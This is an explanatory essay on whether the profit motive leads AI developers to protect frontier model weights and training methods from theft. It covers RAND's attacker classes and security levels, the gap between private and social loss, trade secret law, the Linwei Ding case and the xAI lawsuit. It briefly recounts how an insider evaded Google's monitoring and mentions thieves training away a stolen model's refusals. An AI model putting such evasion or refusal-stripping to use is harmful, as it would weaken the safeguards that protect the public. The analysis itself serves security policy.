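# How far the profit motive protects frontier AI models from theft

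## What AI developers have to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of these companies keep their models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers can send questions and get answers without receiving a copy of the model.

A thief targeting a frontier AI developer would look for model weights, the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities, or for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Both are valuable because outsiders lack them. The law treats such information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret.

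Some people think companies need no push to take those measures. The strongest form of their argument is that weights and insights are the most valuable things a developer has. A rival who got hold of them could sell a similar product without paying for the research, and the developer would bear that loss. The developer also knows better than any regulator where its secrets are and who can reach them. They conclude that a company that cares only about profit will guard its secrets well, whether or not a law requires it.

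Developers have said much the same about the value of what they own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*). He added that Chinese spies were almost certainly targeting companies like Anthropic, and wanted the US government to step in. That request counts against the idea that the owner's interest in protecting its secrets is enough. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing described model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage, and warned investors that copying could erode the company's lead and let competitors launch products at lower cost. The research organization RAND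 called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

Companies can have motives other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. The claim under test concerns only the protection a company would provide if profit were its sole motive.

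### Weights

A language model is a long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights until these predictions are good. The developer then saves the final weights as files. Anyone who loads the same files onto suitable chips and runs the same calculation has the same model.

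The files are big but can fit on an ordinary hard drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download, has roughly 2.8 trillion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side*. At one byte per parameter, that is about 2.8 terabytes.

Almost all the expense is in training, the process of finding the right numbers. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $7 for a million words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides computing power, the thief needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

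Theft of weights also differs from theft of a painting because the original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and cannot recall the copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers likewise lose control of weights they publish deliberately. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, has explained that developers can see less of what people do with a model on their own machines than with one they reach over the internet. A thief could therefore use the model for things its owner forbids without losing access to it.

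Such losses have happened. By 2024 RAND could point to one clear leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that then ranked among the best in the world, and nobody could undo the damage. (Developers that publish their weights have no such secret left to guard, so the question here concerns those that keep them closed.)

### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or other desirable features of AI systems. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was one. Another was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that stole this method before its inventors published it could have improved every language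 model it trained from then on, even though it would not have gained a finished model.

The sums at stake can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are one year behind needs nearly three times as much computing power to match its competitors. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to use stolen methods could close that gap almost immediately. How long the advantage lasts depends on the method, because some become outdated within a few weeks and others stay useful for years.

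Weights are files, so a company can try to keep every copy in a few well-guarded places. An insight, however, may exist at once in source code, slides, chat messages and the heads of many researchers. Some insights are short enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop for the 2026 study said that even an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party.

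Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how much an insight is worth and how easy it is to defend. This is a problem for the claim that the profit motive protects frontier models, because a secret's high value gives its owner a reason to protect it but doesn't make protection any more feasible.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

The protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. In 2024 RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time, money and existing access behind them. It matched these with five security levels (SL) for model weights, each defined by the attacks it is likely to stop.

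| Class | Type of attacker | Team | Time | Budget | Security level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops these attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most of them |
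| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and company insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but good access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops these groups and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
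| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: may plausibly stop most of these operations |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in more than one row. An intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and reserve OC5 operations for the few targets it wants most. Budgets rise a millionfold from the top row to the bottom, and the largest increases, each a hundredfold, are from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

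RAND's OC3 category includes both disgruntled researchers and foreign hacking gangs. They have little in common, but RAND grouped them because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment.

The wording in the last column gets more cautious further down the table, as in the original. RAND wrote only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. Even a system that is "likely" to stop one attack may fail against repeated attempts. If it stops 95 percent of attempts, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in ten independent tries. The leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, spread across all their targets.

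These levels are estimates based on interviews with 32 experts and on examples of past attacks, because nobody has a reliable count of undiscovered break-ins. The claim is most in doubt for strong attackers, and the experts agreed much less about them than about weak ones.

Even so, the scale is the common standard. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviewers had placed both companies near the middle of the scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which calls the framework widely used. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) grades the industry by the same levels.

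In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They kept the five classes of attacker and added six routes of attack, such as drawing an insight out of an employee in conversation or reading it off a screen. These routes matter mainly because people can communicate insights. Each level for insights builds on the matching level for weights. A company may still reasonably aim for different levels, such as SL4 for weights and SL2 for insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

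### Well guarded for whom?

Guarding something "well" can mean well enough for the owner or well enough for everybody. Suppose a pharmacy keeps $20,000 worth of opioid painkillers in a back room, and burglars have a 10 percent chance of stealing them in any given year. On average, the pharmacist loses $2,000 a year. A safe that costs $500 a year and cuts the chance to 2 percent reduces that loss by $1,600, so the pharmacist buys one. A night guard would remove the remaining risk for $30,000 a year, but that risk costs the pharmacist only $400 a year, so the pharmacist doesn't hire one.

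Suppose that the burglars sell the pills on the street, and that the overdoses do $2 million of harm. The private loss, which is what the theft costs the owner, is still $20,000. The social loss, which is what it costs everyone, including the owner, is $2,020,000. With the safe in place, the town can expect to lose $40,400 a year, so a guard for $30,000 would be well worth the money to the town. The pharmacist can still decline to hire one without making a mistake, because the pharmacy has reached its commercial limit, the level of protection beyond which another dollar of security saves the owner less than a dollar of expected private loss.

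An AI developer is in a similar position if a theft would hurt people other than its shareholders. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that authoritarian states could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. Little of that harm would show up in a developer's accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer" might have the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and that even the whole insurance industry might not. The passage is about AI catastrophes in general, not theft specifically. Still, damage too large for the insurance industry would probably be too large for the company to cover, and other people would bear the rest.

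With algorithmic insights, the company's loss could instead exceed society's. When a broadly useful technique spreads, the company that found it usually suffers commercially, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the effect on society highly contested. If rivals learn to train good models more cheaply, their customers may gain more than the inventor loses, but the rivals may also learn to build something dangerous sooner. So a large private loss doesn't by itself imply a large social one, and for some insights the profit motive might even produce more secrecy than the public would want.

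The claim could still be true. A pharmacist with $20 million of pills in the back room would hire the guard even if he didn't care about the neighbors, because a 2 percent risk would then cost him $400,000 a year. If weights are valuable enough to their owner, the commercial limit might likewise be high enough to give the public all the protection it needs.

How far the profit motive protects a model depends on how much the owner would lose from a theft, how much effort the attacker makes and the price of protection. A bigger potential loss justifies spending more on security. Greater effort by the attacker can raise or lower that spending. The owner may buy better security against a somewhat stronger attacker, but doing so would waste money if the attacker could defeat any security the owner could afford. The price of protection determines how many effective measures are worth buying.

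## What a theft would cost the owner

If someone copied a model, its developer would lose whatever income the copy took away. That loss is different from what the developer spent on the model or what customers pay for it, the two figures people often use to judge its worth. Suppose a restaurant spends $50,000 developing a hot sauce that then brings in $200,000 a year. If a cook copies the recipe and opens a restaurant in another country, the owner still has the recipe and all the customers, and loses nothing. If the cook opens across the street, the owner might lose $60,000 a year. The losses differ even though the sauce's development cost and earlier income are the same in both cases.

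The $50,000 is spent whether or not anyone steals the recipe, so it gives the owner no reason to buy a lock. The $200,000 matters only to the extent that a theft would reduce it. The private loss from a theft is the profit the owner would have made without it, minus the profit the owner makes after it. An owner who cares only about profit won't pay more than that to prevent the theft.

The theft of an AI model could hurt its owner more by forcing prices down than by taking customers. A hypothetical developer has $10 billion a year in sales and spends 40 cents of every dollar on running the model. If a thief sets up a copy and takes 5 percent of the customers, the developer loses $500 million in sales but saves the $200 million it spent serving them, a net loss of $300 million a year. If it also has to cut prices by 10 percent to keep the other customers, it loses another $950 million a year.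 These losses last only until newer or free models make the stolen one obsolete.

The cost of training a model is a better guide to what a thief saves than to what the owner loses, and the two amounts can be very different. A theft that saves the thief $200 million in training costs might cost the owner $2 billion in profit, or nothing.

### What thieves could do with the weights

A rival that sold access to a stolen model would threaten the owner's revenue most directly. But to compete at scale, it would also need huge numbers of chips, software that divides the work among them, engineers who keep the service running, and customers who trust it with their data. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state like Russia could make money this way, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. An unreleased model might sell well at first, but Banerjee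 expects the owner to respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief. The essay lists motives briefly and offers no data. If Banerjee is right about scale, the main threat to revenue is another large AI company, which already has the chips, engineers and customers.

That rival would most easily win customers who pay by the token and can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. Customers who have built a model into their daily work would find it harder to leave. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54 percent of the enterprise coding market. Many customers run it inside the automated systems that test and release their software. PitchBook estimated the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months and argued that switching costs last longer.

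The owner would probably find out about the theft, since the rival has to show its product to customers. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The owner could then type the passphrase into a service it suspects and take the result to court.

Rivals can also get some of a model's abilities without stealing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a rival already has much of a model's ability from distillation, a theft costs the owner only the extra business the rival gains from having the weights. Nobody has published a good estimate of that loss.

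A government could also steal the weights and pass them to companies in its own country. Those companies would still need chips and engineers, but they would have customers at home and little fear of being sued there. The owner's loss would depend on whether they offered the model where the owner does business. Anthropic bars access from some regions, so a copy used only there would take few of its sales. Anthropic would lose more if the companies offered the model in Brazil or Germany, where it competes for customers.

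The owner would be less certain to discover a stolen model that was altered or kept private than one sold openly in its original form. A company that kept training the stolen model might erase its response to the passphrase. If the company kept the model private and used it only to write training data for its own product, the owner would have even less to find. The government might instead sell the weights to other states. Banerjee guesses that some would pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights are worth that much if free models are only a couple of months behind.

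An intelligence service that used the model in secret would need a few engineers and enough chips to run it for its own staff. It could train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous work. It wouldn't need customers and would take none from the owner. The owner might never learn of the theft, and might lose no money from it. To a company that cares only about profit, preventing this theft is worth very little, however much harm the service does with the model.

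The owner could still lose money in two ways. First, it could eventually lose its lead. Banerjee imagines a model that a developer uses internally and that makes AI research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could catch up, and companies in that country might take the developer's customers years later. Second, the public could learn of the theft. Zhou recounts that Anthropic warned investors that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its technology, or even seeming to fail, could bring regulatory action, reputational harm and lost business. The government could also react to a serious theft as it did in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put global export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended all customer access to them until the department lifted the restrictions.

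If a thief published the weights, the owner would find out almost at once. Anyone could download the files, but most people couldn't run them, because a 2.8-terabyte model would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most users would rent the model from a hosting company instead. If many hosting companies offered it, competition would push the price down toward the cost of running it, and the owner would have to cut its own price or lose customers. Large cloud companies would risk lawsuits by hosting a stolen model, so the owner might keep most of its corporate customers and lose mainly those willing to use an illegal copy. Banerjee thinks activists are more likely than states to publish a model, because revealing what it had stolen would harm a state's diplomatic relations.

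Thieves who use a stolen model to compete for the owner's customers have to operate openly, but an intelligence service can use one in secret. A company that bases its security budget on the losses it has noticed would therefore leave out these hidden thefts, which cost it the least but may do the most harm to everyone else.

### Are the secrets worth more than the weights?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some algorithmic insights more strategically valuable than any single model, because a stolen method can improve every model a thief trains afterward. At the pace they cite, better methods made training roughly three times as efficient each year. Developers were also increasing the computation they used to train frontier models about fivefold a year, so better methods supplied a substantial part of the combined increase in effective computation, which was about fifteenfold a year.

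Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress in methods. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on the amount of computation used to train it, F, and on the quality of its algorithms, b:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra computation. Ho and colleagues estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share training methods. They found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from computation alone, a developer would have had to multiply F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. So after a year of progress, a developer needed about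 a sixth as much computation to reach a given capability.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave different values of k, and the resulting estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. The highest estimate came from Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues trusted less than the others. If sixfold is right, a competitor whose methods are three months old needs about 1.6 times as much computation as the leader to reach the same performance.

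A year later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave similar evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He can see how much computation the company's models took to train. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

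Those numbers mean that more thieves could use stolen methods. A cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months at 40 percent of its top speed. Many companies own that much hardware. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that clusters too small for regulators to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all, so the largest may have used more computation.

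A thief with little hardware would gain much less. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help only in large training runs. In an invented example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. DeepSeek had both good methods and the hardware to use them. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

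Stolen methods also wouldn't keep a thief at the frontier for long, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor and C is computing power for research. Under that model, a thief with as much research labor as the victim but a quarter of the computing power would progress at about 54 percent of the victim's speed. The thief would catch up on the day of the theft and then fall behind again, unless it kept stealing.

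Developers treat even hints about their progress as sensitive. When OpenAI published measurements from its training runs in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He explained that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan's article gave Anthropic's measurements in return. Neither company published its methods, which would have revealed much more than the measurements.

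For a competitor that trains its own frontier models, a leader's full set of current methods is probably worth more than any one set of weights. A competitor without large clusters would benefit more from the weights. The owner should also fear losing its methods more than its weights when the thief is well equipped. Such a competitor would sell a model it had trained itself, so testing the model with a passphrase would not reveal the theft, and the competitor could say that its own researchers had found the same technique. The owner would lose future sales without being able to prove that theft was the cause.

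Banerjee thinks a model's weights reveal its architecture but little else about how the developer made it, unless the developer trained it on internal documents. Still, attackers who got far enough into a company to copy the weights have probably taken many of its secrets too.

### Anthropic's revenue and share price

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. If a thief took 1 percent of sales at that rate for a year, Anthropic would lose around $670 million in revenue, but less in profit, because it would no longer pay to serve those customers. The "$100 million secrets" that Amodei mentioned in early 2025 would each be worth about 13 hours of sales at the same rate.

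The loss from the same theft could look much larger if measured by the share price. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. That is about 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so investors were paying mostly for expected growth. If news of a theft lowered the share price by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $17.5 billion, more than a quarter's revenue.

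In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic had also committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing power, which it would owe even if a competitor with stolen methods took some of its customers. But it had $131 billion on hand, so it could survive a loss that would bankrupt most companies.

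According to Zhou, Anthropic told investors that outsiders had already tried to copy, distill, extract or reverse-engineer its models, and might keep trying. It warned that it could lose its lead to cheaper products and that others could reproduce its models' abilities without its safety controls. These warnings are weak evidence about how much money is at stake, because lawyers put nearly every plausible danger into a prospectus so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't told. Nolan counted about 94 pages of such risks in a filing of roughly 300.

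### What thefts have cost other companies

No frontier developer has published an account of what a theft cost it, so the best evidence comes from other industries. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, made the electronics and software that control wind turbines. Its biggest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, had more than $800 million in contracts with it. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary, who secretly downloaded the source code for the control software. Sinovel then put the stolen software into its turbines and stopped buying from American Superconductor.

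A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018 of stealing from American Superconductor. The Justice Department said that because of the theft, American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The judge put the company's losses at more than $550 million. Sinovel agreed to pay the company $57.5 million, about a tenth of the judge's figure.

The loss was so large because Sinovel already had the factories, engineers and buyers it needed for its turbines, and lacked only the code. American Superconductor also depended on Sinovel's orders, so losing that customer for any reason would have caused part of the fall in its share price. An AI developer with thousands of corporate customers is safer from this kind of collapse, since no single customer provides most of its revenue. But a competing AI developer with its own chips and customers would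 be in much the same position as Sinovel. American Superconductor also had the advantage of being able to find its software in turbines that Sinovel had sold, some in Massachusetts.

Researchers have tried to measure such losses across many companies with event studies, which compare how a company's shares moved when news came out with how they would normally have moved that day, given the rest of the market. In a 2001 article in *The Business Lawyer*, Chris Carr and Larry Gorman reported that shares in companies whose secrets had been the subject of US criminal cases fell when the thefts became public. In *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*, Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2003) looked at a wider range of break-ins and found a highly significant fall in share prices when intruders reached confidential data, but no significant fall when they didn't.

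These results support the idea that losing secrets costs shareholders money, but they leave out every theft that stayed hidden, which would include most thefts by a careful intelligence service. Share prices may also fall because investors expect lawsuits and new security spending as well as stronger competitors, and investors may be wrong about all three.

### Is the loss huge or modest?

The argument that a theft would cause a huge loss depends on the developer's lead. If AI speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead can use its better models to get further ahead, and most of its value may come from keeping its lead. A competitor with enough chips that stole both the weights and the methods could erase that lead in a day. The company would have to cut prices for all its customers while still paying for the computing power it had ordered. If such a theft took 10 percent off Anthropic's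 value on its first day of trading, shareholders would lose $175 billion. On that view, almost any security measure that made the theft much less likely would pay for itself.

The loss could be modest because the owner would keep its model, staff, chips and contracts. Most thieves lack the means to serve millions of customers, and most of those with the means have reputations to protect and assets that a court could reach. Large customers are slow to switch. Competitors already learn a good deal from the owner's model through distillation, and the owner's next model will soon replace the stolen one. If a theft cost Anthropic 2 percent of its sales for six months, it would lose about $670 million at the third-quarter rate, or roughly half a week's revenue.

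For the weights of a model already on sale, the case for a modest loss seems stronger, given what a thief would need to compete. A huge loss becomes believable if the thief takes current research methods, or an unreleased model that speeds up research, and has the computing power to use them. Few thieves fit that description. The most likely is a foreign developer backed by a government, and American courts would struggle to reach that developer.

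## How competitors and criminals are held off

A competitor with customers and offices in the United States is easier to hold off than a foreign developer backed by a government, because the model's owner can sue the competitor for theft. Threatening a lawsuit costs the owner almost nothing until it has to sue. Criminals fear courts less, but they steal to make money, so an owner can often stop them by making the theft unprofitable. If the profit motive protects frontier models against anyone, it should protect them against competitors and criminals.

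### What the law asks of the owner

Under US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1839), information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Unpublished weights and training methods plainly have this kind of value, so a developer's rights depend mostly on the measures it has taken.

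The statute doesn't list those measures. Judges usually look for confidentiality agreements, passwords, limits on who can open a file and warnings to staff, and they weigh the cost of further precautions against the benefit. In 1970 a federal appeals court heard a case about photographers who had flown over a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Texas. Their pictures could have revealed a secret way of making methanol. DuPont could have hidden the site under a temporary roof, but the court ruled that the law didn't require such an expensive defense against a simple trick. Judge Richard Posner reasoned similarly in a 1991 case about Rockwell, a printing press maker that kept its parts drawings in a vault but let suppliers keep many copies. Posner wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security" and let the case go to trial, because tighter control of the drawings would have made it harder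 to do business.

An owner that meets the test can ask a federal judge for an injunction, an order that bars the thief from using the secret. It can also claim damages for its own loss and for any further profit the thief made. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount as punishment. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. A person convicted of stealing trade secrets faces up to 10 years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater.

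A developer gains these legal rights by protecting its weights adequately, and better protection adds little to them. One that already has access limits, activity logs and signed agreements would be in much the same legal position if it moved its weights to computers with no internet connection. The move would be profitable only if it cost less than the thefts it prevented would have.

The remedies also deter a competitor that has assets to lose. Suppose a competitor would gain $1 billion from a stolen training method. If it lost in court, it might have to give up the $1 billion and pay another $2 billion as punishment. The theft would stop being profitable once the chance of losing in court rose above one in three. An injunction could also force the company to withdraw its product, and its managers could go to prison. A large theft would be hard to keep secret because the engineers who used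 the method might ask where it came from.

Trade secret lawsuits can be expensive. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, shares worth about $245 million to settle a lawsuit over files that an engineer had taken from Google before joining Uber. Sinovel, whose main business was in China, paid American Superconductor about a tenth of the loss the judge had found.

Deterrence can reduce the amount a developer can profitably spend on security. Suppose a theft by a competitor would cost the developer $1 billion, and without the threat of lawsuits there would be a 5 percent chance of one each year. A security measure that halved that chance would save $25 million a year on average. If fear of lawsuits has already cut the chance to 1 percent, the same measure saves only $5 million a year, and a developer that cares only about profit won't pay $10 million a year for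 it. The developer then goes without a measure that might also have stopped an attacker with no fear of American courts, such as an intelligence service.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows that a company's protections can be enough to satisfy a jury and still do little against an insider. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped its chips train AI models efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential files about the company's data centers.

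The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes Google's security measures. Guards and cameras watched the buildings, and employees badged in at the front entrances. The network required two-factor authentication, and a data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as an employee logging in from one place and badging in at another. Google also limited the network access of employees who traveled to China.

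Ding got around all this with ordinary office software. For about a year from May 2022, he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and the trial evidence covered over two thousand pages. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding took no model weights, but the files would help someone build the machines that train models.

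Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and was there again in late 2023. While he was away that December, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work in the United States.

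Google didn't notice Ding's uploads until December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. He didn't mention the hundreds of files he had uploaded earlier. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Ding had resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

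Google's logs recorded Ding's theft but did not stop it. They later served as evidence, which a company needs if it expects the courts to help protect it. Ding was an insider, which puts him in RAND's OC3 class, but he needed none of the money or specialists that the class allows for.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google's measures hadn't been reasonable. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in dispute, that some documents carried no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already revealed part of their contents. The jury still convicted Ding in January 2026 on all seven counts of stealing trade secrets. So the law can punish a theft of trade secrets even when the company left many of them open to its whole staff and didn't notice the theft for a year and a half.

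The jury also found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage, for which prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those convictions for lack of evidence, but the convictions for theft stood. Chhabria saw only signs that in late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

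Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary the Chinese start-up had offered him. Miller put the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000.

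In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, on the Beijing start-up incubator that had funded it, and on three companies linked to the incubator. By then the Justice Department was appealing Ding's espionage acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding was appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

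A year in prison would frighten many engineers, but it is much less than the maximum, and Ding came within days of leaving the country. His lawyer said that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. If so, the theft cost Google little apart from the investigation, and it's hard to argue that, for its shareholders, the company had spent too little on security. If Ding had reached Beijing and joined a company with chips and engineers, the same weak controls could have been very expensive.

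### When the secrets walk across the street

Ding took documents, but researchers who change jobs also take what they know, and the law does much less to stop that. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached xAI employees and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including source code.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but it hadn't alleged that OpenAI told them to steal anything or that they used stolen secrets in their new jobs. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote (quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026)).

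xAI rewrote its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again in June. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to misappropriate secrets. Asking a recruit to talk about past work was not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarized the ruling, and this time Lin gave xAI no chance to amend. The company appealed. In an opening brief in August, it argued that Lin had misapplied the law and brushed aside supporting allegations from its former employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

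If the case had gone further, xAI would have needed evidence that OpenAI used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm analysis, expects proving use to be among the hardest questions in such cases. Finding the same technique independently is legal, so a similar method isn't proof of theft. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states made trade-secret cases harder for owners to win when it threw out a $40 million verdict in another industry and ordered a new trial. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the jury had been wrongly told that the accused company had to prove that outsiders could have discovered the secrets lawfully.

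If a researcher leaves with a method in their head, the new employer therefore probably has a well below one in three chance of losing in court. Developers can't do much about this by contract, because most of them are based in California, which refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. They can pay researchers enough to stay, or let fewer of them know each secret. The xAI case gives every developer some reason to do both, though OpenAI had begun to restrict what its staff knew before xAI sued.

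### Copying through the front door

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, takes revenue from a developer without a break-in. The copier pays for the answers like any other customer, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it.

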